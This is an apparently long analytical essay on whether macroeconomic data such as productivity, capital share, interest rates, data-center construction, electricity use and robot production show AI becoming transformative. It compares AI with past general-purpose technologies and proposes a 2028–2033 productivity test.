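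Other ways of counting give higher figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that last winter's rate was 18 percent, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by their number of employees. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of the executives' firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

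None of these rates is comparable to electricity's share of factory power, because by their method of counting, a steam-powered factory with one electric motor would have been a user of electricity. A closer match is Korinek and colleagues' estimate that people did 1.4 percent of all work with AI in mid-2026. Devine's figures imply that electric motors supplied about 0.3 percent of factory power in 1889. If their share grew at a steady percentage rate to just under 5 percent in 1899, it passed 1.4 percent in about 1895, some 13 years after Edison began selling power.

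AI therefore reached that level more than three times as fast as electricity if we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But companies were selling AI long before that. Google put neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, into its phones' voice search in 2012. If we count from then, AI took 14 years and was no faster than electricity. An even earlier starting point is 1980, when the computer maker DEC began using an "expert system", a program of hand-written rules, to configure customers' orders.

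The next table adds the three historical lags to four possible starting dates for AI.

| Start of AI's clock | With computing's lag from the microprocessor (24 years) | With electricity's lag (40 years) | With steam's lag (80 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980: expert systems | 2004 | 2020 | 2060 |
| 2012: neural networks in phones | 2036 | 2052 | 2092 |
| 2022: ChatGPT | 2046 | 2062 | 2102 |
| 2025: widely available AI agents | 2049 | 2065 | 2105 |

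These dates are too far apart to serve as a forecast. Historians also choose their starting points in hindsight, counting from Watt rather than Newcomen because they know which engine led to the factories and railways of the 19th century. Nobody yet knows whether ChatGPT will look like Watt's engine or Newcomen's. AI might even be a late stage of computing, as motors for individual machines were a late stage of electrification. Its effects could then come quickly, because the computers and networks it needs are already in place.

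A test should therefore set a calendar date rather than a number of years since AI was invented. If AI's starting point is 2012 or later, the historical lags imply no visible effect on national productivity before 2036. Ordinary growth until then would be consistent with earlier technologies, while a broad acceleration traceable to AI by 2030 would be faster than their history suggests. Speed alone would not make AI transformative, however. Even in its best years, computing added less than two percentage points to annual growth.

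## Output, productivity and the division of income

If AI raises growth beyond what earlier technologies achieved, the increase should eventually appear in the national accounts. The economist William Nordhaus worked out what signs to expect in them as an "economic singularity" approached, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates a similar list every month. In 2026 its measures of output and productivity are ordinary, but several of its measures of investment and capital's income are high.

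### Nordhaus's six tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) models an economy that uses labor and rapidly improving computing capital. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labor. If it is below 1, labor remains the bottleneck, and better computers eventually stop affecting growth. If it is above 1, firms rely more and more on capital, and growth accelerates without limit.

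The acceleration can take decades to become visible. In one simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth explodes only after about 70 years.

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. In his simulation, the economy reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 percent of income. The model implies five signs of an approaching singularity, and a sixth test checks whether official statistics are missing the growth.

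| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding for the United States |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1 | Unclear: estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by nearly half a point a year since 2000 |
| The ratio of capital to output rises ever faster | No: it had fallen slowly since 1960 |
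| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Unmeasured gains from computing raise TFP in other industries | No |

At 0.47 points a year, capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 2100. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labor's share of nonfarm business output at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. At the same pace, the remaining 47.3 percent would grow to 80 percent by about 2096, close to the earlier date. A straight-line projection is a poor guide to a process that is supposed to accelerate, so these dates mainly show that the trend has not sped up much.

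Nordhaus also examined consumer spending on 89 types of goods and services since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, as the weak-link model predicts. Digital goods and services, such as internet access and computers, were a partial exception, because their combined share rose as they became cheaper.

### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of Nordhaus's signs for its Transformation Tracker: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It left out the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and unmeasured productivity growth because regular estimates are hard to find, though it hopes to add some from one of its own projects. It also left out the ratio of capital to output, which could move in either direction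 during a transformation.

The lab then added output growth, interest rates, energy use and a measure it calls the network-adjusted private capital share. This last measure is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, both at the product's maker and at all its suppliers. For example, if a robot sells for $100, its maker might pay $30 in wages, keep $20 as a return on capital and spend $50 on parts. If the parts supplier pays $20 to workers and $30 to owners of capital, then owners of capital receive $20 from the maker and $30 from the supplier, and the robot's adjusted capital share is 50 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines without any paid human work.

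The lab scores each of its 12 indicators as follows:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from that trend.
2. It generates many artificial histories with the same properties and fits a new trend to each, to allow for uncertainty about the trend.
3. It simulates values for the years after 2019, centered on the trend's level in 2010.
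4. It compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated ones. A reading at or above the 95th percentile is "strong evidence", and one from the 80th up to the 95th is "mild evidence". A reading at or below the 20th percentile is "contradictory evidence", and anything else is neutral.

The update of July 1, 2026 has two strong results, four mild and six neutral.

| Indicator | Result | Recent behavior |
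|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively so |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Still rising, as it has for years |
| Adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
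| Adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Still rising, as it has for years |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |
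| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

For May, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had reported two strong results, three mild and seven neutral.

### How much the scores mean

Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 5 percent chance of a strong result and a 20 percent chance of at least a mild one.

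| Result | Expected by chance among 12 indicators | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 | 2 |
| Mild or strong | 12 × 0.20 = 2.4 | 6 |
| Contradictory | 12 × 0.20 = 2.4 | 0 |

If the indicators were independent, the probability of six or more mild or strong results would be only about 2 percent. Getting that many looks like good evidence that something has changed, but it is much weaker evidence of transformation, for two reasons.

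The first is the choice of 2010 as the baseline. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year for decades, and its one-year averages vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. The cutoff for strong evidence is then about 1.6 points above the 2010 level. The old trend alone would take the share past that cutoff by about 2016, years before ChatGPT. The lab deliberately chose this baseline because it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. But a trend is about as likely to continue if AI is ordinary software as if it is transformative, and the lab describes both of the strong results as coming from continuing trends. If the lab instead extended each trend to 2026 and tested whether the indicator had risen above it, both results would probably become neutral.

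The current share of information equipment is not by itself evidence of a transformation, because the share was as high in the early 2000s and no transformation followed. It fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to that level.

The second reason is that the indicators are related. Software counts toward two of them, and a boom in data centers could raise electricity generation, interest rates and the share of information equipment at once. Such links do not change the average number of high scores, but they make high scores more likely to occur together. If the 12 indicators formed four independent groups of three, and the indicators within each group always moved together, the probability of six or more mild or strong results would be 18 percent instead of 2 percent.

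Which indicators score high is more informative than how many do. Three of the six high-scoring indicators measure the kinds of capital businesses own, and a fourth, electricity generation, is also closer to an input than an outcome. All three indicators of output and productivity are neutral. Someone who expects AI to be ordinary software could have predicted this combination from the investment boom alone.

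### Interest rates as a signal

Interest rates could in principle give earlier warning than output, because they depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Borrowers must then offer a higher return to persuade them. In the simplest version,

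real interest rate = impatience + (growth of consumption ÷ σ)

The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming the same amount later. Here σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years, not the elasticity between tasks or between capital and labor. If impatience is 1 percent and σ is 1, consumption growth of 1 percent a year implies a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent a year implies a real rate of 31 percent.

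The ten-year interest rate would rise long before the growth arrived. If investors were sure that growth would be 1 percent for seven years and 30 percent for the next three, the ten-year rate would be roughly (7 × 2 + 3 × 31) ÷ 10 = 10.7 percent. Even a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth next year would raise the one-year rate from 2 percent to about 4.3 percent. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they do not expect to see, so a high rate could not show whether investors expected prosperity or catastrophe.

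Chow and colleagues tested the theory using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. Higher real interest rates accompanied higher expected growth and tended to precede higher actual growth. None of the data include growth near 30 percent, so applying the theory to growth that fast means extrapolating from small differences in growth to a very large one.

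Real rates can also be high for reasons unrelated to AI. Central banks move them in the short run, and investors demand extra return if they worry about future rates, a government's ability to repay or how easily they can sell a bond. Heavy borrowing to build data centers could also raise rates, whether or not the data centers turn out to be useful.

Economists also disagree about whether transformative AI would raise real interest rates at all. Nordhaus wrote that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the return on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In that model, households compete to build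 up wealth before AI arrives, which pushes one-year rates to between 10 and 16 percent.

Bond prices do not fit the simple theory well. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds on and around 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 when leading AI companies released major models. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

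Taken at face value, this means good news about AI made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a slightly lower chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations compatible with faster growth. AI might enrich people who own shares and leave the typical buyer of safe bonds worse off. It might direct income to wealthy households that save most of it, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. The data do not show which of these explanations is correct.

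The Stanford lab rejected the ratio of capital to output because its direction was ambiguous, and the same objection applies to interest rates. A real ten-year rate of 10 percent would still be striking, since little besides transformative AI could produce it without a fear of default. But the moderately high rates of 2026 are weak evidence either way, and a return to low rates would not count strongly against transformative AI.

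### Productivity and labor's share in late 2026

Productivity growth has recovered from the slow 2010s, but only to about its long-run average. The table combines figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and an August 2026 essay by Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| 1995 to 2004 | Nearly 3.0 |
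| The 2010s | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Syverson dates the current acceleration in productivity growth to mid-2022, and growth has averaged about 2.2 percent since then. If that continued for a decade, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than at the pace of the 2010s. AI probably did not start the acceleration, because companies were still spending little on it in 2022. Another possible cause is that Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates during the pandemic, which may have moved workers into more productive firms. AI could be contributing now, and it becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts.

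Productivity growth varies widely by sector. Over the latest year, output per hour rose 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations but fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 2.0 percent a year since 1987. Someone who chose a sector after seeing these figures could make AI's effect on productivity look large or nonexistent.

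Labor's share of 52.7 percent is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose only 0.7 percent over the year, much less than productivity. Labor's share has been falling for a quarter of a century, so a record low would be likely even without AI.

The speed of the fall would be more useful evidence. In the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, labor's share of national income starts at 60 percent in mid-2026 and falls by the start of 2030 to 59.4, 56.1 or 45.2 percent. If the trend that Nordhaus measured continued, it would lower the share by about 1.6 points over those three and a half years, more than AI does in the modest scenario. A fall of one or two points would therefore reveal almost nothing about AI. A fall of 10 points would be about six times as fast as the old trend and very hard to explain as its continuation. (The bureau's share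 covers only nonfarm business and is lower to begin with, so a test should use changes in one series and not mix the two.)

### Sectors that use AI more

If AI is already raising productivity, productivity growth should have picked up most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson compared each sector's use of AI in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. A sector's contribution is its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked, so a sector with 10 percent of the hours and 2 percent annual productivity growth contributes 0.2 percentage points a year.

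Information, finance and professional services use AI the most, while mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants use it the least. Productivity tended to improve more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be a coincidence. It is weak mainly because of retail, which uses little AI but saw its productivity accelerate sharply. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is considerably less likely to be chance, though Syverson warns against ignoring a sector because it is inconvenient.

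About half of the later period came before the release of ChatGPT, so some of the improvement in information or finance must have other causes. Sectors that were already modernizing may also have been quicker to adopt AI. The comparison would be more convincing if it listed the sectors in advance, including retail, and measured whether productivity growth rose after they adopted AI.

### One quarter, two answers

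Measured productivity growth can depend a lot on which release of the data is used. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020, after raising its estimate of output growth by 1.2 percentage points and lowering its estimate of hours growth by 0.1. On the same day, it revised manufacturing productivity from growth of 0.3 percent to a fall of 0.5 percent.

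Much of the instability comes from expressing a single quarter as an annual rate, which multiplies any error by about four. Growth over the whole year changed only from 2.1 percent to 2.4 percent. A revision of 1.3 points to one quarter's annual rate would change a five-year average by only about 0.07 points (1.3 ÷ 20). Averaging does not remove the problem completely, since the bureau sometimes revises several years at once, but it makes the result far less likely to depend on which release is used.

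Measuring over a longer period also helps to separate lasting change from a temporary boost. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, point out that most innovations raise productivity growth only until everyone who wants them has them. General-purpose technologies raise it for longer. Recessions and recoveries can also distort productivity figures over short periods. In 2020 measured productivity jumped and then fell back, probably in large part because the pandemic changed who was working.

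### A proposed threshold for productivity

A productivity test of whether AI is exceptional needs a threshold above the growth rates reached with earlier general-purpose technologies. According to Syverson, the booms from those technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, and productivity grew by more than 2.5 percent a year for at least ten years. Annual productivity growth has never risen by 5 to 10 percentage points across a whole economy.

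The next table adds the largest of these historical boosts to two possible estimates of what growth would be without AI.

| Growth without AI | Largest historical boost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (the 2010s) | 1.5 points | 3.0% |
| 2.2% (average since 1947) | 1.5 points | 3.7% |

The first total matches the boom of 1995 to 2004. The second is deliberately generous, because the average since 1947 already includes earlier booms. Rounding it up to 4 percent leaves some room for revisions and for five-year averages, which vary more than ten-year ones.

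This reference therefore proposes testing whether US nonfarm business output per hour grows by an average of at least 4 percent a year from the fourth quarter of 2028 to the fourth quarter of 2033, according to the bureau's first revised release for the final quarter. That is a rise of about 22 percent over the five years, compared with 11 or 12 percent at the long-run average. The 4 percent threshold is a judgment based on American history, and someone who preferred the first baseline could reasonably choose 3.5 percent.

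The test has to cover the whole nonfarm business sector because single industries have grown faster before. Output per hour in American factories, for instance, rose by about 5.6 percent a year in the 1920s. It is fair to compare measured growth in the age of AI with the historical rates because those were also measured, with whatever distortion the productivity J-curve caused at the time.

The growth in *AI 2040* would easily pass the test. The middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where the economy grows 5.4 percent in 2030, would probably pass if that pace continued. The median economist forecasts GDP growth of about 3.5 percent even by mid-century if AI becomes very capable, which would probably fail.

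Passing this test would show that AI had raised productivity faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did, and with a shorter lag. It would not by itself show a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, since 4 percent is far below explosive growth. Researchers would also have to check how much of the gain came from TFP rather than from installing more equipment. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP grows 7.3 percent a year in 2030, compared with 1.0 percent without AI.

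Failing this test would be strong evidence against an economic takeoff by the early 2030s, but only weak evidence against one in the late 2030s or later. An average between 3 and 4 percent would equal or modestly exceed the best of the earlier booms. Both sides could claim that result as support, so they should agree beforehand to treat it as inconclusive.

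## Construction, electricity use and robots

Data centers are AI's most visible physical effect so far. American spending on building them nearly doubled in the year to October 2026, while output per hour grew at its usual pace. Data-center construction and power use are inputs to AI, so they would rise in a speculative boom as well as at the start of a transformation.

Past infrastructure booms differed in how much they changed economic growth. In 1846, at the height of Britain's railway mania, Parliament authorized about 9,500 miles of new line. Companies never built about a third of it, and many shareholders lost heavily, but railways soon raised British productivity growth. In the late 1990s, American telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than they could use, and most of it carried no traffic when the industry crashed in 2001. Streaming video and cloud computing later used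 much of it, but economic growth stayed within its usual range.

The miles of track or cable laid during either boom did not show how much the technology would change the economy. Share prices afterward were no better a guide, since both booms ruined investors but left useful equipment behind. The same is true of data centers. A crash in AI investment would show that companies had built too much too soon, which is compatible with any of the main views about AI.

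### How large the building boom is

Data-center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, 93.9 percent more than a year earlier (Peck, 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*). The St. Louis Fed's *Total Construction Spending* (2026) gives a rate of $2,215.7 billion for all construction, so data centers made up 4.7 percent of the total. These figures cover the buildings but not the chips inside them, which cost far more.

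The rest of the industry is shrinking. The next table uses the Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026*, which counts data centers as offices. Amounts are annual rates in billions of dollars.

| Type of construction | September 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices, including data centers | 121.6 | 162.3 | +33.4% |
| Power | 172.5 | 191.7 | +11.1% |
| Highways and streets | 145.3 | 150.9 | +3.9% |
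| Housing | 944.2 | 861.2 | −8.8% |
| Factories | 205.0 | 170.2 | −17.0% |
| All construction | 2,245.8 | 2,186.1 | −2.7% |

Construction spending outside private offices and data centers fell by about $101 billion, or 4.7 percent. The bureau does not adjust these amounts for inflation, so if building costs rose, the amount of building fell by more than 4.7 percent.

Data centers may be taking workers and equipment from other projects. In *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*, Obando (2026) quotes Ken Simonson, the chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, as saying that other projects are "being held back". But the association's *Construction Spending Climbs in August From July but Trails Year-ago Level* (2026) also cites scarce labor and the rising cost of materials and borrowing. The spending figures rule out a general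 construction boom, but as EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026) rightly cautions, they cannot show whether the data center boom caused the decline elsewhere.

Part of the apparent jump in data-center construction since April is probably a revision. Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026) gives the bureau's first estimate for April as $50.7 billion, which would mean that construction doubled in six months, but the latest data imply a rate of about $54 billion as early as October 2025.

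### Electricity in proportion

The International Energy Agency (IEA), in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts the world's total consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025, so data centers' share was

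485 ÷ 28,600 = 1.7 percent

REGlobal reports an IEA forecast that total electricity consumption will grow by 3.6 percent a year through 2030. It would then reach about 34,100 TWh, with data centers using 2.9 percent. Excluding data centers, consumption would grow by about 3.3 percent a year.

According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centers' electricity use rose by 17 percent in 2025, which comes to about 70 TWh. Solar output rose by about 600 TWh that year, more than data centers' total use. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main sources of growth in electricity demand.

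Data centers matter more in the United States. The IEA expects American demand to grow by nearly 2 percent a year through 2030, with data centers responsible for about half of the increase, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. This growth follows years of stagnation but is slow by mid-20th-century standards. The US Energy Information Administration puts growth at 9.8 percent a year from 1949 to 1959, when Americans were buying appliances and air conditioners and industry was expanding.

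| Electricity use | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1949–59 | 9.8% | 7 years |
| World, forecast to 2030 | 3.6% | 20 years |
| World without data centers, forecast to 2030 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| United States, forecast to 2030 | Nearly 2% | 35 years |
| United States without data centers, forecast to 2030 | About 1% | 70 years |

Even a return to 8 or 9 percent growth in electricity generation would not show that AI was transformative, because ordinary technologies have produced growth that fast before. By that standard, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab is generous to count the recent growth as even mild evidence of a transformation.

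Electricity use is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. The IEA says the power needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. By 2030, data centers could do many times more work with only twice the power. They could also use more power because people have switched to more demanding tasks.

### Measures that distinguish better

A better measure is one that a speculative boom would leave unchanged or push in the opposite direction.

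| Measure | Speculative boom in AI | AI that makes physical work much easier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used outside data centers | Little change | Rises quickly as automated factories multiply | Electric cars and heating also raise it |
| Time from permit application to operation | Rises as projects compete for equipment | Falls | New laws can also shorten it |
| Homes or factories built per hour of work | Little change | Rises | Prefabrication moves some of the hours to other industries |
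| Price of a standard building | Rises as builders compete for workers | Falls in the end | It might rise at first in a transformation too |

A typical American power project finished in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, compared with less than two years for one finished in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Most of that time goes to studies, permits and queues rather than construction. AI could soon help with the paperwork, but faster applications might only lengthen the queue if the grid did not grow.

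The Bureau of Labor Statistics already tracks what contractors charge to build certain fixed designs, including warehouses and schools. Because the designs are fixed, a shift toward larger or fancier buildings doesn't look like inflation. But prices include profits, which rise when contractors are busy, so hours of work measure more directly whether building has become easier.

### The long decline in construction productivity

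In their 2023 paper *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson calculate that output per U.S. construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Overall U.S. productivity rose greatly over the same period.

Construction statistics may understate how much builders produce. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, and if the index counts better insulation or wiring as a price increase, measured output will be too low. Goolsbee and Syverson avoided this problem by counting houses, which requires no price index, and found that the number built per worker had fallen or stagnated for decades. Adjusting for the larger size of newer houses did not reveal strong growth. They also found that builders had become less efficient at turning materials into finished structures.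 States with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of construction, though in most industries they would.

Regulation may partly explain why construction productivity has stagnated. In their 2024 paper *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues found that homes built per worker rose strongly between 1940 and 1970 and then fell sharply. They argue that local land-use rules keep projects small, which keeps building firms small and gives them little reason to invest in new methods. If they are right, better robots alone would raise productivity less in housebuilding than in factories, because a builder who can put up only ten houses at a time has little use for an automated production line.

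Construction productivity has shown little sign of recovery since 2020. Syverson's 2026 comparison of industries puts construction among those that use AI least, and contractors still complain that they cannot find enough workers. Spending figures cannot show whether productivity has recovered, because they do not measure how many hours a building takes. Since productivity has long declined despite decades of ordinary software, a large and lasting rise would be some evidence of transformative AI.

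### The argument for an industrial explosion

People who expect AI to transform the physical world think robots and factories will make more robots and factories with little or no human labor, not just that AI will help existing builders work a little faster. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this *The Industrial Explosion*, the title of their 2025 essay for the research group Forethought.

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to start by directing human workers step by step, which they think could multiply physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work, and with existing technology the whole system of robots, factories and power plants could build a copy of itself in about a year. Much later, machines on the scale of living cells might copy themselves in days or weeks. Those machines rely on technology nobody has built, so the one-year estimate matters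 most for the next decade or two.

The central measure is the doubling time, or how long the automated system takes to produce another system of the same size. An economy that doubles every year is a thousand times as large after ten years. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, argues that such speedups have happened before. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers and every 15 years since industry began. A fall from 15 years to one would be a smaller speedup than either of those, but two earlier cases are weak evidence for predicting a third.

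Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the doubling time from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all human thinking work and can therefore operate robots, and calculates how fast the economy could expand if it put all its output into growth.

A toy version shows how the method works. Suppose an automated economy consists only of factories and power plants, and each factory needs one power plant to run. In a year, a factory can build either two more factories or one power plant. Building one of each takes

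0.5 + 1 = 1.5 years of a factory's work

so 100 factories can add about 67 such pairs in a year, and the economy doubles in about 16 months. If a power plant took twice as much work, each pair would take 2.5 years of a factory's work, and the economy would double in about two years. Inputs that are slow to build do not cap the economy's size in this calculation, but they do lower its growth rate.

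Using the real tables from 2017, Binder finds that physical output would double about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would change the result little, because they make up a small part of total output. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. One that stopped using fossil fuels would take closer to two years at today's costs.

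Today's economy grows much more slowly than one with robot workers could, partly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. There is little point in investing more of it in factories that nobody can staff. Robots would remove that labor shortage, and they could be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it worked at a quarter of a person's speed, it would still pay for itself in about 24 weeks.

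The transition would be slower than the steady growth that follows, because the economy starts with few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's simulation, total output doubles only after several years. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, growing 19 percent a year, and then doubles again in two. Robot output reaches tens of millions within a few years. At first the prices of physical goods rise, idle factories reopen, and more people may work in factories.

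American factory construction fell by 17 percent in the year to September, so the building boom expected from transformative AI has not begun. The fall is not evidence against Binder's argument, because Binder writes that current systems are not close to the level of AI it requires.

### Where the argument could fail

The estimate depends most on the assumption that an AI able to do every remote job could also do physical work. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that surgeons operate using robots. Machines can therefore do skilled work when someone competent controls them. But people used those machines to work where a person could not go, not because they were fast or cheap. Robots that fold laundry or assemble boxes are better evidence that AI can control machines itself, though they are far from being able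 to build a power plant.

Almost the whole supply chain must also be automated, or a shortage of human labor will limit output again. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before running short of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. This requires office workers and drivers to learn the tasks that are hardest to automate with robots. If nobody could change jobs, output could rise only about 3.6-fold under Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula with their preferred value of σ.

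The one-year figure is also a maximum, not a forecast of what people would choose. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of what they produce to avoid falling behind their rivals, but voters might prefer to spend more of it on homes and services. Even quite generous consumption would leave growth far above anything on record, as the 20-month estimate shows.

### A worked example with robots

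Factories installed 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, according to *World Robotics 2025*, a report by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. This brought the number in operation to about 4.66 million, 9 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and that output was doubling about every eight years. Reaching 10 million a year would require about a 17.5-fold increase, or about 4.13 doublings.

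| Doubling time for robotic arms | Time to reach 10 million a year |
|---|---|
| 98 months (the trend from 2022 to 2025) | 34 years |
| 24 months | 8 years |
| 16 months | 5.5 years |
| 12 months (the pace of an industrial explosion) | 4 years |
| 10 months | 3.4 years |

Ten million robots a year would still be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Annual robot production could double several times before it visibly affected the world's supply of labor.

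Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière think this trend is probably an anomaly, since production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. If the trend continued, parts would run short around the start of 2028. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into force, and the present supply is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought reducers.

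Denain and Rivière also use wartime production to estimate how fast robot output could grow if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar rise would cut the doubling time for robotic arms to 10–16 months. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. They think that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 seems clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

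These estimates assume that ordinary engineers and workers run everything. A doubling time of about a year could therefore come from strong demand alone, without robots doing much to build robots. Investors could also buy millions of robots that turned out to be of little use.

The amount of human work in each robot would show the difference. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, plans a staff of 500 for a factory meant to produce 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière think 60 percent of that target is more realistic. If each employee works 1,800 hours a year, final assembly would take

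500 × 1,800 ÷ 6,000 = 150 hours of human work per robot

with many more hours in the mines and factories that supply the parts. For robot output to double every year without more human workers, the total for the whole supply chain would have to halve every year. A boom run by people would show more robots and more workers together. The Stanford lab's adjusted capital share for electronics measures something close to this, in dollars instead of hours, and it has been flat or falling slightly.

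### Limits that have little to do with AI's ability

Data centers already face shortages of equipment, including gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, and delays caused partly by slow approvals and grid connections, according to the IEA. Many developers plan to generate their own power from natural gas, but the agency's satellite tracking shows that many of these projects are still at an early stage. The November outlook says that planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and that developers will not build all of them.

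Local opposition is growing as well. On November 3, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution. The votes will take time to affect construction, because developers already have approval for many projects. Peck quotes Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, as saying these projects would sustain the boom for "the next few quarters".

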